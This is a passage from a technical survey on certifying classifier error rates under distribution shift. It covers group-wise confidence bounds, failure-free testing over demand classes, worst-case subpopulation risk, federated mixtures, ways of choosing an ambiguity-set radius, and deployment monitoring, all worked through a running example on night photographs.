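where R_s is the error rate in group s and d_TV is the total variation distance between the old and new group shares. For the speech system this is 0.3 × 2 points, or 0.6 points. The unrestricted total variation ball follows the same formula with every recording as its own group. Error rates then range from 0% to 100%, and the allowance is 30 points.

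*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adds that the direction of the change matters as well as its size, since a shift towards groups with low error improves performance. It also explains that training for average performance on unbalanced data can make a model rely on misleading patterns in the larger groups, which widens the gap in error rates between groups. A group that was rare in the data and becomes common in use may therefore be the one the model handles worst.

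### Testing each group separately

The 1.6% figure uses only the overall error rate. A tester who records errors by group can compute a more informative bound. In the running example, the classifier misreads 100 of 1,000 night photographs and none of 9,000 day photographs. Splitting the 5% allowance for sampling error equally between the groups gives Clopper-Pearson upper limits of 12.0% at night and 0.04% by day. At a site with 30% night photographs, the error rate is then at most 0.3 × 12.0% + 0.7 × 0.04%, or 3.6%, which meets the 5% requirement. The smallest unrestricted total variation ball containing this site gives a bound of 21.2%. At a site with 50% night photographs, the grouped bound is 6.0%, so the classifier fails the requirement.

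Without a breakdown by group, a sound overall guarantee can hide the problem. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) certifies a system that decides which intensive-care alarms to suppress. The overall risk stayed within the 5% limit in every run. But in the 6% of evaluations that lacked a usable pulse waveform, the risk was 7.5% (16 of 213 cases), compared with 2.9% (180 of 6,133) where all the signals were present. These counts overstate the evidence because they pool three runs that reuse some of the same events, but the risk was higher without the waveform in every run. At these rates, a ward where half the alarms lacked the waveform would have an overall risk of 5.2%.

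### Failure-free tests over classes of demand

Engineers of safety systems dealt with changes in the mix of inputs before machine learning made them common. A nuclear plant's protection system must shut down the reactor when certain events, called demands, occur. IEC 61508, the functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives a way to bound the probability q of failure on demand when a system passes all its tests. The chance of passing N tests is (1 − q)^N, so with confidence 1 − δ, q is at most about ln(1/δ)/N. For 3,000 tests and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.001.

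The method assumes that the test data and the demands in operation have the same distribution. It also assumes independent tests, a reliable way of detecting failures, and more than 100 tests, all without failures. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out how the bound changes when the distributions differ.

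They sort demands into classes that cannot occur together. Class i has n_i tests, an unknown failure probability q_i and a share p_i of the demands in operation. The chance of a clean record across all classes is the product of the terms (1 − q_i)^(n_i). The tester keeps every combination of failure probabilities for which this chance is at least δ, and looks among them for the highest overall failure probability, Σ p_i q_i. Because (1 − q)^n is never more than e^(−nq), every combination that the tester keeps satisfies

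$$\sum_i n_i q_i\ \le\ \ln(1/\delta).$$

The left side works as a budget. Raising q_i by a small amount costs n_i times that amount and adds p_i times that amount to the overall failure probability. The worst combination therefore spends the budget on the class with the highest p_i/n_i, and the bound is

$$\sum_i p_i q_i\ \le\ \max_i\Big(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\Big)\ln(1/\delta).$$

If the test shares equal the operational shares, every ratio is 1/N and the formula reduces to the one in IEC 61508. Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate a mismatch between the shares with an example of five classes and 3,000 tests, in which a tenth of the demand moves from class 5 to class 3.

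| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share of demand after the shift | (p/n) ln(1/δ) after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.051 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.0008 |

The formula's bound rises from 0.001 to 0.051, since by this formula the 3,000 tests are equivalent to only 59 under the new profile. An exact numerical solution gives 0.040. Six tests without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure probability in class 3 is at most 39%, and multiplying this by the class's 10.2% share of the new profile gives 0.040. An older formula, which adds up a term for every class, gives a value far below 0.040 for the same example and so is unsafe.

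Adding only 300 tests restores the bound for this shift to 0.001 if they all go to class 3. But if the tester does not know which class will gain the extra tenth of demand, the worst case is now class 1, which has 234 tests and could rise to 17.8% of demand. The bound in that case is 0.0022 in the published table, or 0.0023 by the formula. Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, keeps the bound at 0.001 whichever class grows. Having 3,000 clean tests in each class would support the 0.001 claim for every possible mix of classes.

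This certificate assumes that the failure probability within each class is the same in operation as in testing. If the demands in class 1 become harder, for instance because several plant parameters now change at once, q_1 rises and the bound can fail even though the test record is unchanged. An untested class could add its whole share of demand to the overall failure probability. The formula also applies only to systems that had no failures in testing, so a classifier with a 1% error rate needs separate confidence limits for each group, as in the night example.

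### Subpopulations nobody listed

Testing by group works only if the tester has named the right groups. Li and colleagues show that this can be hard, using data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The error of the best dose-prediction model varies far more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. In their method, the tester chooses only a list of attributes Z, such as age, region or time of day, and a minimum share α. The ambiguity set then contains every subpopulation that makes up at least α of the data and differs from the rest only in its distribution of Z.

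Let μ(z) be the average loss over the cases with attributes z. The worst-case risk is the average of μ over the worst share α of the data:

$$W_\alpha=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(0,\;\mu(Z)-\eta)\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the density-ratio ball with a cap of 1/α, applied to μ(Z) instead of to the loss on each input. If Z includes the whole input and its correct answer, μ is the loss itself and the restriction disappears. In the running example, if Z is only the time of day, μ is 10% at night and 0% by day.

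| Smallest share α | Unrestricted worst case | Worst case by time of day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 10% |

The restricted bound cannot exceed the night-time error rate, because the adversary cannot give extra weight to the misread photographs within the night. The bound applies to a new site only if the site's night photographs resemble those in the test set. If most of the mistakes are on unlit roads and the new site has more such roads, its error rate can exceed the bound. Adding street lighting to Z would cover that case and raise the bound.

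Li and colleagues have to estimate μ, because only the losses on individual cases can be observed. On one part of the data, they fit a model that predicts the loss from Z. They then use it on another part to find the fraction α of cases with the highest predicted loss, and add a correction for the prediction error there. The corrected estimate is roughly the average measured loss on the cases the model selects. A badly fitted model may select the wrong cases, which makes the estimate too low. The confidence intervals are valid only in the limit of large samples, and only if the fitted model improves fast enough as the sample grows. The finite-sample results contain unspecified constants. Since the method gives an estimate without a proven upper bound, it is not a certificate in the strict sense.

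It can still detect weaknesses that averages miss. On 4,788 warfarin patients, the prediction loss in the worst 5% was up to six times the average for all four models compared. A second test compared four land-use classifiers on satellite images from before 2014. Three had nearly the same accuracy, about 61%, and the fourth had 59% but the lowest average loss. A different model did best on the worst subpopulations, which were defined by region, year and other metadata. It was built on CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model did best overall, with 56% accuracy against 51% to 53% for the others. Its lead was largest on images from Africa, where its average loss was 3.08 and the others' was at least 4.46. This comparison covers only one dataset and four models, but the worst-case figures were computed from the older images alone.

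### Holding some variables fixed

A hospital that orders more blood tests than the one where developers tested a diagnostic model may have the same kinds of patients. Letting every recorded variable shift would then give too pessimistic a result. Subbaswamy and colleagues evaluated a real diagnostic model with all its input variables free to change, and the worst case had a very different distribution of ages from the original data. To prevent this, they divide the variables into three sets and write the distribution as

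$$P(V\mid W,Z)\,P(W\mid Z)\,P(Z).$$

The variables Z keep their distribution, the variables W may change given Z, and the remaining variables V follow from W and Z as before. For the hospital, Z holds the patients' demographics and disease status, and W records whether a doctor ordered the test. The worst-case risk has the same form as that of Li and colleagues, except that the threshold η becomes a function of Z:

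$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\eta(Z)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\max\big(0,\;\mu(W,Z)-\eta(Z)\big)\Big].$$

The adversary must now take the worst share α separately within each kind of patient, so the mix of patients stays the same. If Z is empty and W contains all the inputs, the result is covariate shift.

Suppose the classifier in the running example makes mistakes only on photographs taken on rainy nights, which are 2% of the test set, and misreads half of them. If both weather and time of day may change and α is 0.1, rainy nights can rise to 20% of the photographs and the error rate to 10%. If only the weather may change and the share of night photographs stays at 10%, the worst case is that all the night photographs are taken in rain, and the error rate is 5%.

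Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They estimated its worst-case accuracy from 10,000 emergency patients at one hospital, where doctors ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital with similar patients, doctors ordered the test for 23%. The model was less accurate there, and its accuracy was about equal to the estimated worst case for a subsample with the same ordering rate, well within the 95% confidence interval. This supports the method for one shift at one pair of hospitals. They also chose the subsample size using the second hospital's ordering rate, which a tester would not know before deployment.

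The restriction fails if changing W also changes how V depends on W and Z. Doctors may order the test because a patient looks ill in a way that the records do not capture. If the new hospital tests everybody, a tested patient there is on average healthier than a tested patient in the original data, even with the same age and disease status. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore treat such a shift as a change of policy only when the variables in Z account for doctors' reasons for ordering the test. They also point out that a single dataset cannot show how a model will perform in situations absent from the data. Emergency department data, for example, cannot be used to reliably estimate performance in an intensive care unit.

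Estimation is harder for small subpopulations. The variance of the estimate grows with 1/α², and the smoothing in many fitted models can hide rare regions of high loss, which makes the estimate too low. Li and colleagues also dispute the proof that Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator corrects for errors in the fitted quantities, particularly the threshold η. The estimator may be sound even if they are right, because the true η minimizes the formula, so a small error in η has only a second-order effect.

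### Mixtures of sites

When test data come from several hospitals or customers, the natural groups are the sites. Liu and colleagues study federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. They assume that the deployment distribution is a mixture of the clients' distributions in unknown proportions, and they place a Wasserstein ball around each client's data to account for sampling error. Each client's worst-case loss can then be computed separately. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the client with the highest worst-case loss, so the overall certificate is the highest of the clients' certificates.

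*Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) uses the same reasoning to audit language models on several sources of test inputs. A bound that holds for each source also holds for every mixture of them. The paper extends the bound to distributions within a stated total variation distance of a mixture. In the running example, suppose ten sites each supply 1,000 photographs and the classifier misreads ten from each. If a tenth of the 5% allowance is assigned to each site, the limit on each site's error rate is 2.1%, and the same limit holds for every mixture of the ten.

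The confidence levels must be set carefully when there are many clients. If 20 independent clients each have a 95% guarantee, the probability that all 20 guarantees hold may be as low as 36%. Each guarantee must hold with 99.74% probability to keep the joint level at 95%. More data can reduce the effect of this stricter requirement. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) bounds the gap between the certificate and the true loss by the sum of a term from the radii, which shrinks with more samples, and a term from differences between clients, which does not.

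The guarantee does not cover an eleventh site that is not a mixture of the first ten. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Sani and Farnia, 2025) covers new sites by assuming that the tested sites, or clients, are random draws from a population of clients. Its example is an app that the developer can test only on users in Hong Kong but wants to release in New York. The certificate covers every population within a stated f-divergence or Wasserstein distance of the one that supplied the tested clients. For f-divergences, the calculation reweights the clients' average losses as the earlier formulas reweight individual inputs, and each client has to report its loss only once.

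Under this assumption, the number of clients limits the evidence, no matter how much data each one has. If all eleven sites are drawn from the same population, the chance that the eleventh does worse than the other ten is about 1 in 11. Najafi and colleagues also bound the share of clients whose loss exceeds a given limit. With 1,000 clients, 95% confidence and no shift between populations, the sampling margin in that bound is 7.3 percentage points. Even if no tested client came near 5% error, the developer could conclude only that at most 7.3% of clients exceed that limit. For each client with a measured error rate of 1%, the method would also need about 3,100 test cases to show that the true rate is below 5%.

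The experiments tested the bounds on 1,000 simulated clients with 1,000 images each. Bounds computed from 500 clients held for the others. When the mix of image resolutions or colour schemes differed between the two populations, the chi-squared and KL certificates also held and stayed close to the measured curve. Because the differences between clients were simulated, the experiments do not show how far apart two real populations would be.

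### When the groups themselves change

All of these narrower guarantees hold something fixed, usually the distribution within each group. Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, calculate the cost of relaxing that. They certify a model's loss on distributions in which every demographic group has the same proportion of each label. For Hellinger distance they use the identity

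$$1-H(P,Q)^2=\sum_s\sqrt{p_s q_s}\,\big(1-H(P_s,Q_s)^2\big),$$

where p_s and q_s are the old and new shares of group s, and P_s and Q_s are the distributions within it. A change in the shares and a change inside the groups both use up the same radius. If only the shares of groups and labels may change, their bound is exact and comes from a small convex optimization problem. On six datasets it lay close to the highest loss among 30,000 randomly generated distributions. If the data inside the groups may change too, they have to apply the theorem of Weber and colleagues within each group, and the bound is looser.

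A speech system that makes errors on 2% of male recordings and no female ones has an error rate of 1.6% in the 80/20 setting. If the recordings within each group may also shift by a Hellinger distance of 0.1, the worst-case error rate rises to 7.8% for men and 2.0% for women, or 6.7% overall. The small shift within groups adds far more to the worst case than the large change in the groups' shares.

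Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, give a guarantee that weakens by a stated amount when its assumption about the shift is false. They study language models that judge whether answers are correct and output a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Their method allows for uncertainty about the share of each kind of question in deployment. If more than this mix changes, two penalties reduce the guaranteed frequency. One is the total variation distance between the actual input distribution and the one that a pure change of mix would produce. The other is the average total variation distance between the old and new distributions of correct answers to the same input.

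The same reasoning applies to error rates, because total variation distance limits how much an error rate can change. Suppose a tenth of the recordings in the 80/20 setting are in Austrian German, a dialect absent from the test set. The deployment distribution is then within a total variation distance of 0.1 of a distribution in which only the mix has changed, and the certificate rises from 1.6% to 11.6%. To meet the 5% requirement, the distance can be at most 0.034.

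Shihab and Afrin tested the method on 336 artificial changes of mix, where the assumption held, and 336 shifts between real tasks. The label sets contained the right label less than 90% of the time in 13 of the artificial cases and 48 of the real ones, compared with 44 and 128 for a method that ignores the shift. However, most sets gave no answer because they contained both possible labels. The average set had 1.74 labels on the artificial shifts and 1.87 on the real ones.

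They also prove that this is nearly unavoidable when the correct answers may change freely. Without labelled data from the site, any method that guarantees 90% for every conditional shift must include at least 1.8 of the two labels on average. With labelled data, they could check the assumption by comparing answers in matching groups of questions before and after the shift. They found a measurable violation in 16 of the 336 real shifts, or in 3 after correcting for the number of comparisons. Passing the check does not confirm the assumption, because the groups may be too coarse or the samples too small to show a real difference.

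## Setting the radius from evidence about deployment

A certificate bounds a model's performance on every distribution in its set, but it doesn't establish that a particular site's distribution is in that set. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that the guarantee over a Wasserstein ball holds at any fixed radius, but implies nothing about the true distribution if the radius was chosen by rule of thumb. A developer therefore needs evidence about the site, its users and its equipment to set the radius.

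### Measuring the distance to a site

If the site already produces photographs, a tester can try to estimate their distance from the test photographs. Weber and colleagues show that under covariate shift, where the correct answer to each input stays fixed, the Hellinger distance depends only on the inputs, so unlabelled photographs would be enough in principle. But they add that estimating f-divergences for realistic problems "remains largely an open problem". Estimation is easier when only the mix of correct answers changes, because their formula for that case needs only the share of each class.

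A divergence is hard to estimate from photographs because it depends on ratios of probabilities, and almost no photograph occurs twice. A tester therefore has to group similar photographs into cells and compare each cell's share of the photographs from the two sources. Suppose the site matches the test distribution exactly, and the tester sorts 10,000 photographs from each into 10,000 equally likely cells. Each cell then averages one photograph from each source, and chance differences alone produce an estimated total variation distance of about 0.52. With 10 cells the estimate is about 0.017, but the tester misses any change within one of these larger cells.

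Grouping inputs, or replacing each one with any other function of it, never increases the f-divergence between two distributions. This is the data-processing inequality, which *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) also uses. The distance between coarse features is therefore a lower bound on the distance between the full distributions, but setting the radius requires an upper bound.

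An experiment by Weber and colleagues shows how much the choice of features matters. They coloured the handwritten digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red in the training data, and swapped the colours in the test data. The classifier learned to rely on colour, so it was perfect on the training data and failed on the test data. A tester who compared only the shares of red and green images would have found almost no difference between the two sets.

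Changes in the correct labels also don't show up in unlabelled data. Suppose vans make up 6% of the photographs, and a customer decides to count them as trucks. The photographs don't change, so the distance between the input distributions is zero, but the classifier's error rate rises from 1% to about 7%.

Labelled photographs from the site would reveal the change, but they would also make the radius unnecessary there. If the classifier correctly classifies all of 59 randomly chosen photographs from the site, its error rate there is at most 5% with 95% confidence. This test needs far fewer labels than estimating a divergence.

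*When Environments Shift* (2026), which concerns planning around predicted trajectories, simplifies the estimation by comparing only the distributions of prediction errors, where each error is a single number. This still requires data from the new context, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. With 0-1 loss this method is circular, because the loss has only two values and knowing the distance between its distributions amounts to knowing the error rate at the site.

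### Past shifts

A developer with several installations can measure how far each one was from the test distribution and take a high quantile of those distances. Guo proves a finite-sample version of this rule. With T past distances in increasing order and an allowed failure probability β, the radius is the distance at rank

$$k=\lceil (T+1)(1-\beta)\rceil.$$

The proof assumes that the new site and the past ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new site's distance is then equally likely to have any rank among the T + 1 distances, so it is within the radius with probability at least 1 − β. The radius is infinite if k is larger than T, so a finite radius requires at least 19 past sites for a 95% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. In Guo's study of real investment portfolios, the calibration used 12 past periods, too few for a 95% guarantee with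 a finite radius. Those periods also follow one another in time, so Guo does not claim a coverage guarantee based on exchangeability.

Each past distance also has to be measured. Guo proves that the guarantee still holds if the measured values are never too low, and otherwise weakens by the probability that the new site's value is too low. Distances between coarse features are too low almost by construction, so a rule built on them covers the next measured distance, but the true distance may be larger.

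Exchangeability fails if the early customers were the easiest to serve, or if the product moves to a new country. Past shifts can also be larger than a developer would guess. Cauchois and colleagues tested label sets on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets of Recht and colleagues. The standard method's label sets were designed to contain the right label 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet, but they contained it only 88% and 80% of the time. By the two-outcome formula, these drops require a chi-squared divergence of at least about 0.10 for CIFAR-10 and 0.11 for ImageNet. A chi-squared radius of 0.1, at which the running example meets its 5% requirement, would be too small for the ImageNet shift and borderline at best for the CIFAR-10 one.

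Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to set the radius without a record of past shifts. They argue that future data might well differ from today's data as much as parts of today's data differ from the whole. Their procedure draws random directions in the space of input features. A slab is the set of inputs whose position along a direction lies between two values. For each direction, the procedure finds the slab where the label sets have the lowest coverage, among slabs that contain at least a chosen share of the data. It widens the label sets until, for most directions, even the worst slab has the promised coverage, then converts the result into a divergence radius. Their simulations used 5,000 directions and a minimum share of one third.

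In the running example, suppose one direction is brightness and the darkest third of the photographs includes all the night ones. The error rate in that third is 3%. The chi-squared ball with a worst-case error rate of 3% has radius 0.04, but the darkest third lies at a chi-squared divergence of 2 from the whole test distribution, so the ball excludes the subpopulation used to set its radius. The radius only reproduces this classifier's error rate on that third, and a different classifier would need a different radius. The procedure also cannot account for infrared cameras, because the test data contains no infrared photographs.

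Cauchois and colleagues also tested a fixed chi-squared radius of 0.01, the median size of the artificial shifts they applied to nine regression datasets. It restored average coverage to above 95% on five datasets where the standard method fell short. However, the divergences on those five ranged from 0.02 to 3.65, so all five shifts fell outside the ball. The method worked because the shifts harmed coverage less than the worst case would, so good coverage in such a test is weak evidence that a radius is large enough. They call their way of choosing the radius well motivated but heuristic, and say that the right level of robustness is perhaps the most glaring open question.

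### Limits of the operating domain

A vendor can also restrict the conditions in which a product may be used. Suppose the camera maker guarantees that the red channel never drifts by more than 7%. In the colour-shift distance of Kumar and colleagues, this drift moves each photograph by at most 0.1, so the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.1. If service records show that at most three cameras in ten drift at all, and every camera takes an equal share of the photographs, the distance is at most 0.03. With noise of σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.03 adds 2.4 percentage points to the error rate, which gives a certificate of 3.6%. A radius of 0.1 adds 8 points, which is too much.

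*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) supports this use of the radius for training. When the size of a shift is known but its direction is not, the radius can encode the size directly. But a Wasserstein ball limits only the average movement, so a bound that applies the camera maker's limit to each photograph is tighter, where a verifier can compute it.

Even a small limit on pixel noise can translate into a large radius and a weak bound. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value is barely visible, but it moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.55 in Euclidean distance. At that distance, the bound with σ = 0.5 allows a loss of 42 points.

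A limit on untested equipment gives a radius for an f-divergence ball. If a share s of the photographs comes from cameras that the test distribution lacks and everything else is unchanged, the total variation distance is s. The Hellinger distance, by a formula that Weber and colleagues derive for mixtures, is

$$H=\sqrt{1-\sqrt{1-s}}.$$

For a share of 2%, the radii are 0.02 and 0.10, which give certificates of 3.2% and 6.1% in the running example. The second is larger because the Hellinger ball also lets the adversary reweight familiar photographs.

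Such limits hold only if someone enforces them, and they cover only the changes they mention. For example, a guarantee about colour drift does not cover longer nights.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) goes further and estimates how often each condition occurs. For obstacle detection on railways, the method takes the probabilities of different kinds of weather, noise and track, plus simple functions describing how they depend on each other, and an algorithm completes these into a joint distribution. A tester can use this operational profile to reweight test results without a radius. In Wiesbrock's example, a system recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. For the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is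 90.7%. A radius is still useful for covering mistakes in the profile. If the share of dogs is wrong by 10 percentage points, the accuracy changes by one point, provided that the recognition rates for cats and dogs are right.

### Shifts too small to notice

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent set the size of an ambiguity set by asking which alternatives to a model could not be reliably ruled out with the available data. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) applies their idea to a model of government debt. It simulates data from the model and from a distorted version, then uses a likelihood ratio test to guess which one produced each sample. The detection-error probability is the average of the two error rates. It is 0.5 when the two models are indistinguishable and approaches 0 as they become easier to tell apart. With 74 observations, the paper accepts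 distortions with a detection-error probability of at least 0.2.

In Hansen and Sargent's original version, the distortion is the worst case for a particular decision. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) instead computes one radius for the model, to compare estimators under the same amount of misspecification. Certification needs this version, since a developer should not get a different radius for each classifier.

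The threshold converts into a Hellinger radius. The likelihood ratio test's average error is half of one minus the total variation distance between the distributions of whole samples. A detection-error probability of at least 0.2 with n observations therefore implies

$$H\le\sqrt{1-0.4^{1/n}}.$$

For n = 74 observations, the radius is 0.111 and the running example's certificate is 6.9%. For 10,000 observations, the radius is 0.0096 and the certificate is 1.5%. The radius shrinks as n grows even if the new site stays unchanged, so using the size of the test set for n would repeat the mistake of treating a sampling radius as protection against shift. The calculation makes more sense if n is the number of photographs an operator would see at the site before acting, because the radius then covers shifts that could go unnoticed until that point. The calculation still does not justify assuming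 that the site's shift is small.

### Observed changes as a yardstick for hidden ones

A tester can often measure how the recorded features of a site differ, but not how the correct answers or unrecorded conditions do. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, use the first to predict the size of the second. Let μ(X) be the average loss for inputs with recorded features X in the test distribution. The change in expected loss then has two parts:

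$$R_Q-R_P=\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\mu(X)]\big)+\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell-\mu(X)].$$

The first part comes from the change in features and the second from everything else. Jin and colleagues divide the second part by the standard deviation of ℓ − μ(X) under P. They measure the change in features by dividing the change in each feature's mean by that feature's standard deviation, then taking the root mean square of the results.

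A comparison of observed and hidden distribution shift in psychology used 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Adjusting for observed features such as age, gender and education did not explain the differences between sites. *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (2023) had already split the discrepancies between pairs of studies into a part explained by such features and a remainder, and other work on welfare-to-work programmes attributed less than 10% of the discrepancies to features. In the psychology data, however, the hidden shift was usually no larger than the observed one once both were standardized. Prediction intervals that used the observed shift to bound the hidden one had valid coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

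Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, independent disturbances randomly change how likely different kinds of cases are. The disturbances affect recorded and unrecorded features equally. But some of the variation in the outcome comes from the random assignment of treatments, which does not shift between sites, so the standardized hidden shift tends to be smaller than the recorded one.

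Suppose a new site in the running example has 20% night photographs instead of 10%, and time of day is the only recorded feature. The change in mix alone raises the error rate to 2%. The standardized change in the feature is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, and the standard deviation of ℓ − μ(X) is 0.095. If the hidden shift is no larger than the observed one, it adds at most 3.2 points, for an error rate of 5.2%. But Jin and colleagues suggest that the ratio of the hidden shift to the observed one behaves roughly like 0.75 times a standard normal variable. In that case, the ratio would stay below 1 only about 82% of the time, and a 95% bound would have to allow for a ratio of 1.47. That raises the most the hidden shift could add to 4.6 points and the total error rate to 6.6%.

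With only one feature, the rule can fail badly. A site with exactly 10% night photographs would get no allowance for hidden shift. More features would make the rule more stable, but only if the same disturbances affect those features.

Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings like these replication projects, where researchers tried to keep everything the same. They exclude, for example, a switch from university students to middle-aged participants. A vendor who deliberately enters a new market is closer to that case. The evidence also concerns psychological effects, and classifier errors might not follow the same pattern.

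### Calibrating the radius by coverage

Several methods from 2026 choose a radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with a stated frequency. Most are for making decisions, where a radius that is too small can still give good results. In one of Guo's experiments, three radius rules for an inventory problem gave average radii of 9.96, 9.98 and 26.6. All three led to identical orders because the radius only added a penalty to the estimated cost, so the quality of the orders can't be used to judge which radius was right.

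*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), also by Guo, trains a neural network to choose a radius for each day of share trading. The radius was meant to cover the forecast error 90% of the time but did so on 75.5% of days, because the training also rewarded smaller radii and better returns. A radius like this cannot support a certificate, though Guo suggests a conformal adjustment where strict coverage matters.

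*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates a KL radius for a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will change. The KL ball of that radius must contain the distribution that the system later infers from its observations. The calibration works because the system can compute the distance to that distribution after each observation. A tester has no formula for the distance to the distribution of photographs at a site, so only the statistical argument carries over.

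The paper also bounds the coverage for a particular calibration set, which matters for certification because a vendor calibrates once. If the radius is the largest of 19 past distances, the 95% guarantee is an average over possible sets of 19 sites. With probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%, the vendor's set gives a radius that covers less than 90% of future sites. To be 95% confident that the largest past distance covers 95% of future sites, the vendor needs 59 past sites.

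Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from a model that predicts a probability distribution for a single number. They use held-out outcomes to find where its probabilities are systematically too high or too low, and reshape the ball to correct for this. Their radius covers the remaining error in this correction. The proof needs independent calibration data from the population of interest, so the guarantee does not cover a site that has not yet supplied labelled data.

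When each case has only one outcome, we cannot measure the distance to each past distribution. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) warns that without repeated observations in the same context, or strong assumptions, there is no distribution-free guarantee that the true distribution lies in the set. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) avoids measuring distances by assuming that the distribution behind each case is itself a random draw. Conformal prediction limits how often outcomes fall outside a region on average, which also limits the average probability that these hidden distributions place outside it. Distributions that place much more than the average there must therefore be rare.

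The same reasoning gives a simple guarantee for classifiers. Suppose each test photograph comes from a different, randomly chosen site, and the average error rate is 1%. By Markov's inequality, at most one site in five has an error rate of 5% or more. Lowering that bound to one site in twenty would require an average of 0.25% or lower. This argument needs no distance or radius, and it allows any kind of shift between sites. However, it assumes that the new site is a random draw from the same population, and it doesn't predict how that population will change.

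### A radius for the running example

Suppose the vendor has logs from 19 earlier sites, and the highest share of night photographs among them was 22%. If the new site is exchangeable with those, its share is at most 22% with probability at least 95%. The installation contract also limits untested camera types to 2% of the photographs. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution within total variation distance 0.02 of some mixture of the test distributions for day and night photographs, with night photographs making up at most 22% of the mixture.

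The 95% limits from the earlier test by group, 12.0% at night and 0.04% by day, supply the rest. At 22% night photographs they give

$$0.22\times 12.0\%+0.78\times 0.04\%\approx 2.7\%,$$

and the allowance for untested cameras raises it to 4.7%, which meets the requirement. An unrestricted total variation ball would need a radius of 0.14 to contain the same set, and its certificate would be 15.2%.

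The test results and the logs each have a 5% chance of being misleading, so the combined confidence is at least 90%. Raising it to 95% takes 39 earlier sites and a slightly stricter limit on the test errors.

The weakest assumption is that night photographs at the new site are no harder to classify than those in the test set. If the classifier misclassifies 13.5% of them, the bound reaches 5%. The logs contain only the times of photographs, so they provide no evidence about how hard the photographs are to classify. Labelled night photographs from the earlier sites would provide some.

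### Detecting that the site has left the set

Once the system is in use, the vendor can check whether the radius is still large enough. If the probability of any event has changed by more than the total variation radius, the site's distribution is outside the ball. Finding no change does not show that the distribution is inside the ball, because the change may be in a feature the vendor isn't monitoring. In the running example, the vendor can check both conditions without labels, using the camera clocks and serial numbers, but detecting a change in the correct answers requires a labelled sample.

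The table gives the number of independent photographs needed for a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time and detects the stated violation 90% of the time. The figures use the normal approximation.

| What the monitor counts | Limit | True value | Photographs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night photographs | 22% | 30% | 250 |
| Night photographs | 22% | 25% | 1,700 |
| Night photographs | 22% | 23% | 14,900 |
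| Errors in a labelled sample | 5% | 10% | 220 |
| Errors in a labelled sample | 5% | 7% | 1,200 |
| Errors in a labelled sample | 5% | 6% | 4,400 |

Repeated testing increases the delay. A vendor who runs the test every week for a year and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm must run each test at about the 0.1% level. This raises the first row from 250 to about 550 photographs. Photographs from the same day are also not independent evidence about the share over a year, since nights are longer in winter.

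More general monitors have to look for shifts of unknown form. If the tester knew both distributions exactly, a likelihood ratio test on 230 photographs would have an average error of at most 5% for any shift at Hellinger distance 0.1. In practice the tester doesn't know the new distribution in advance, so a monitor needs more photographs or detects only certain kinds of change.

In Guo's simulated sequence of abrupt and gradual changes, the method that kept adjusting the radius recovered its coverage 123 observations after the abrupt change. A method that gave more weight to recent data took 292 observations, and the radius calibrated only once never recovered. These delays come from a single run in which the methods could measure their error after each step.

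At a site where staff can label 20 photographs a day, detecting an error rate of 10% takes about 11 days, and detecting 7% takes about two months. If the correct answers arrive late, as with many medical diagnoses, detection takes that much longer, and the classifier's error rate stays above its limit in the meantime.

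## Reporting the largest shift a performance target survives

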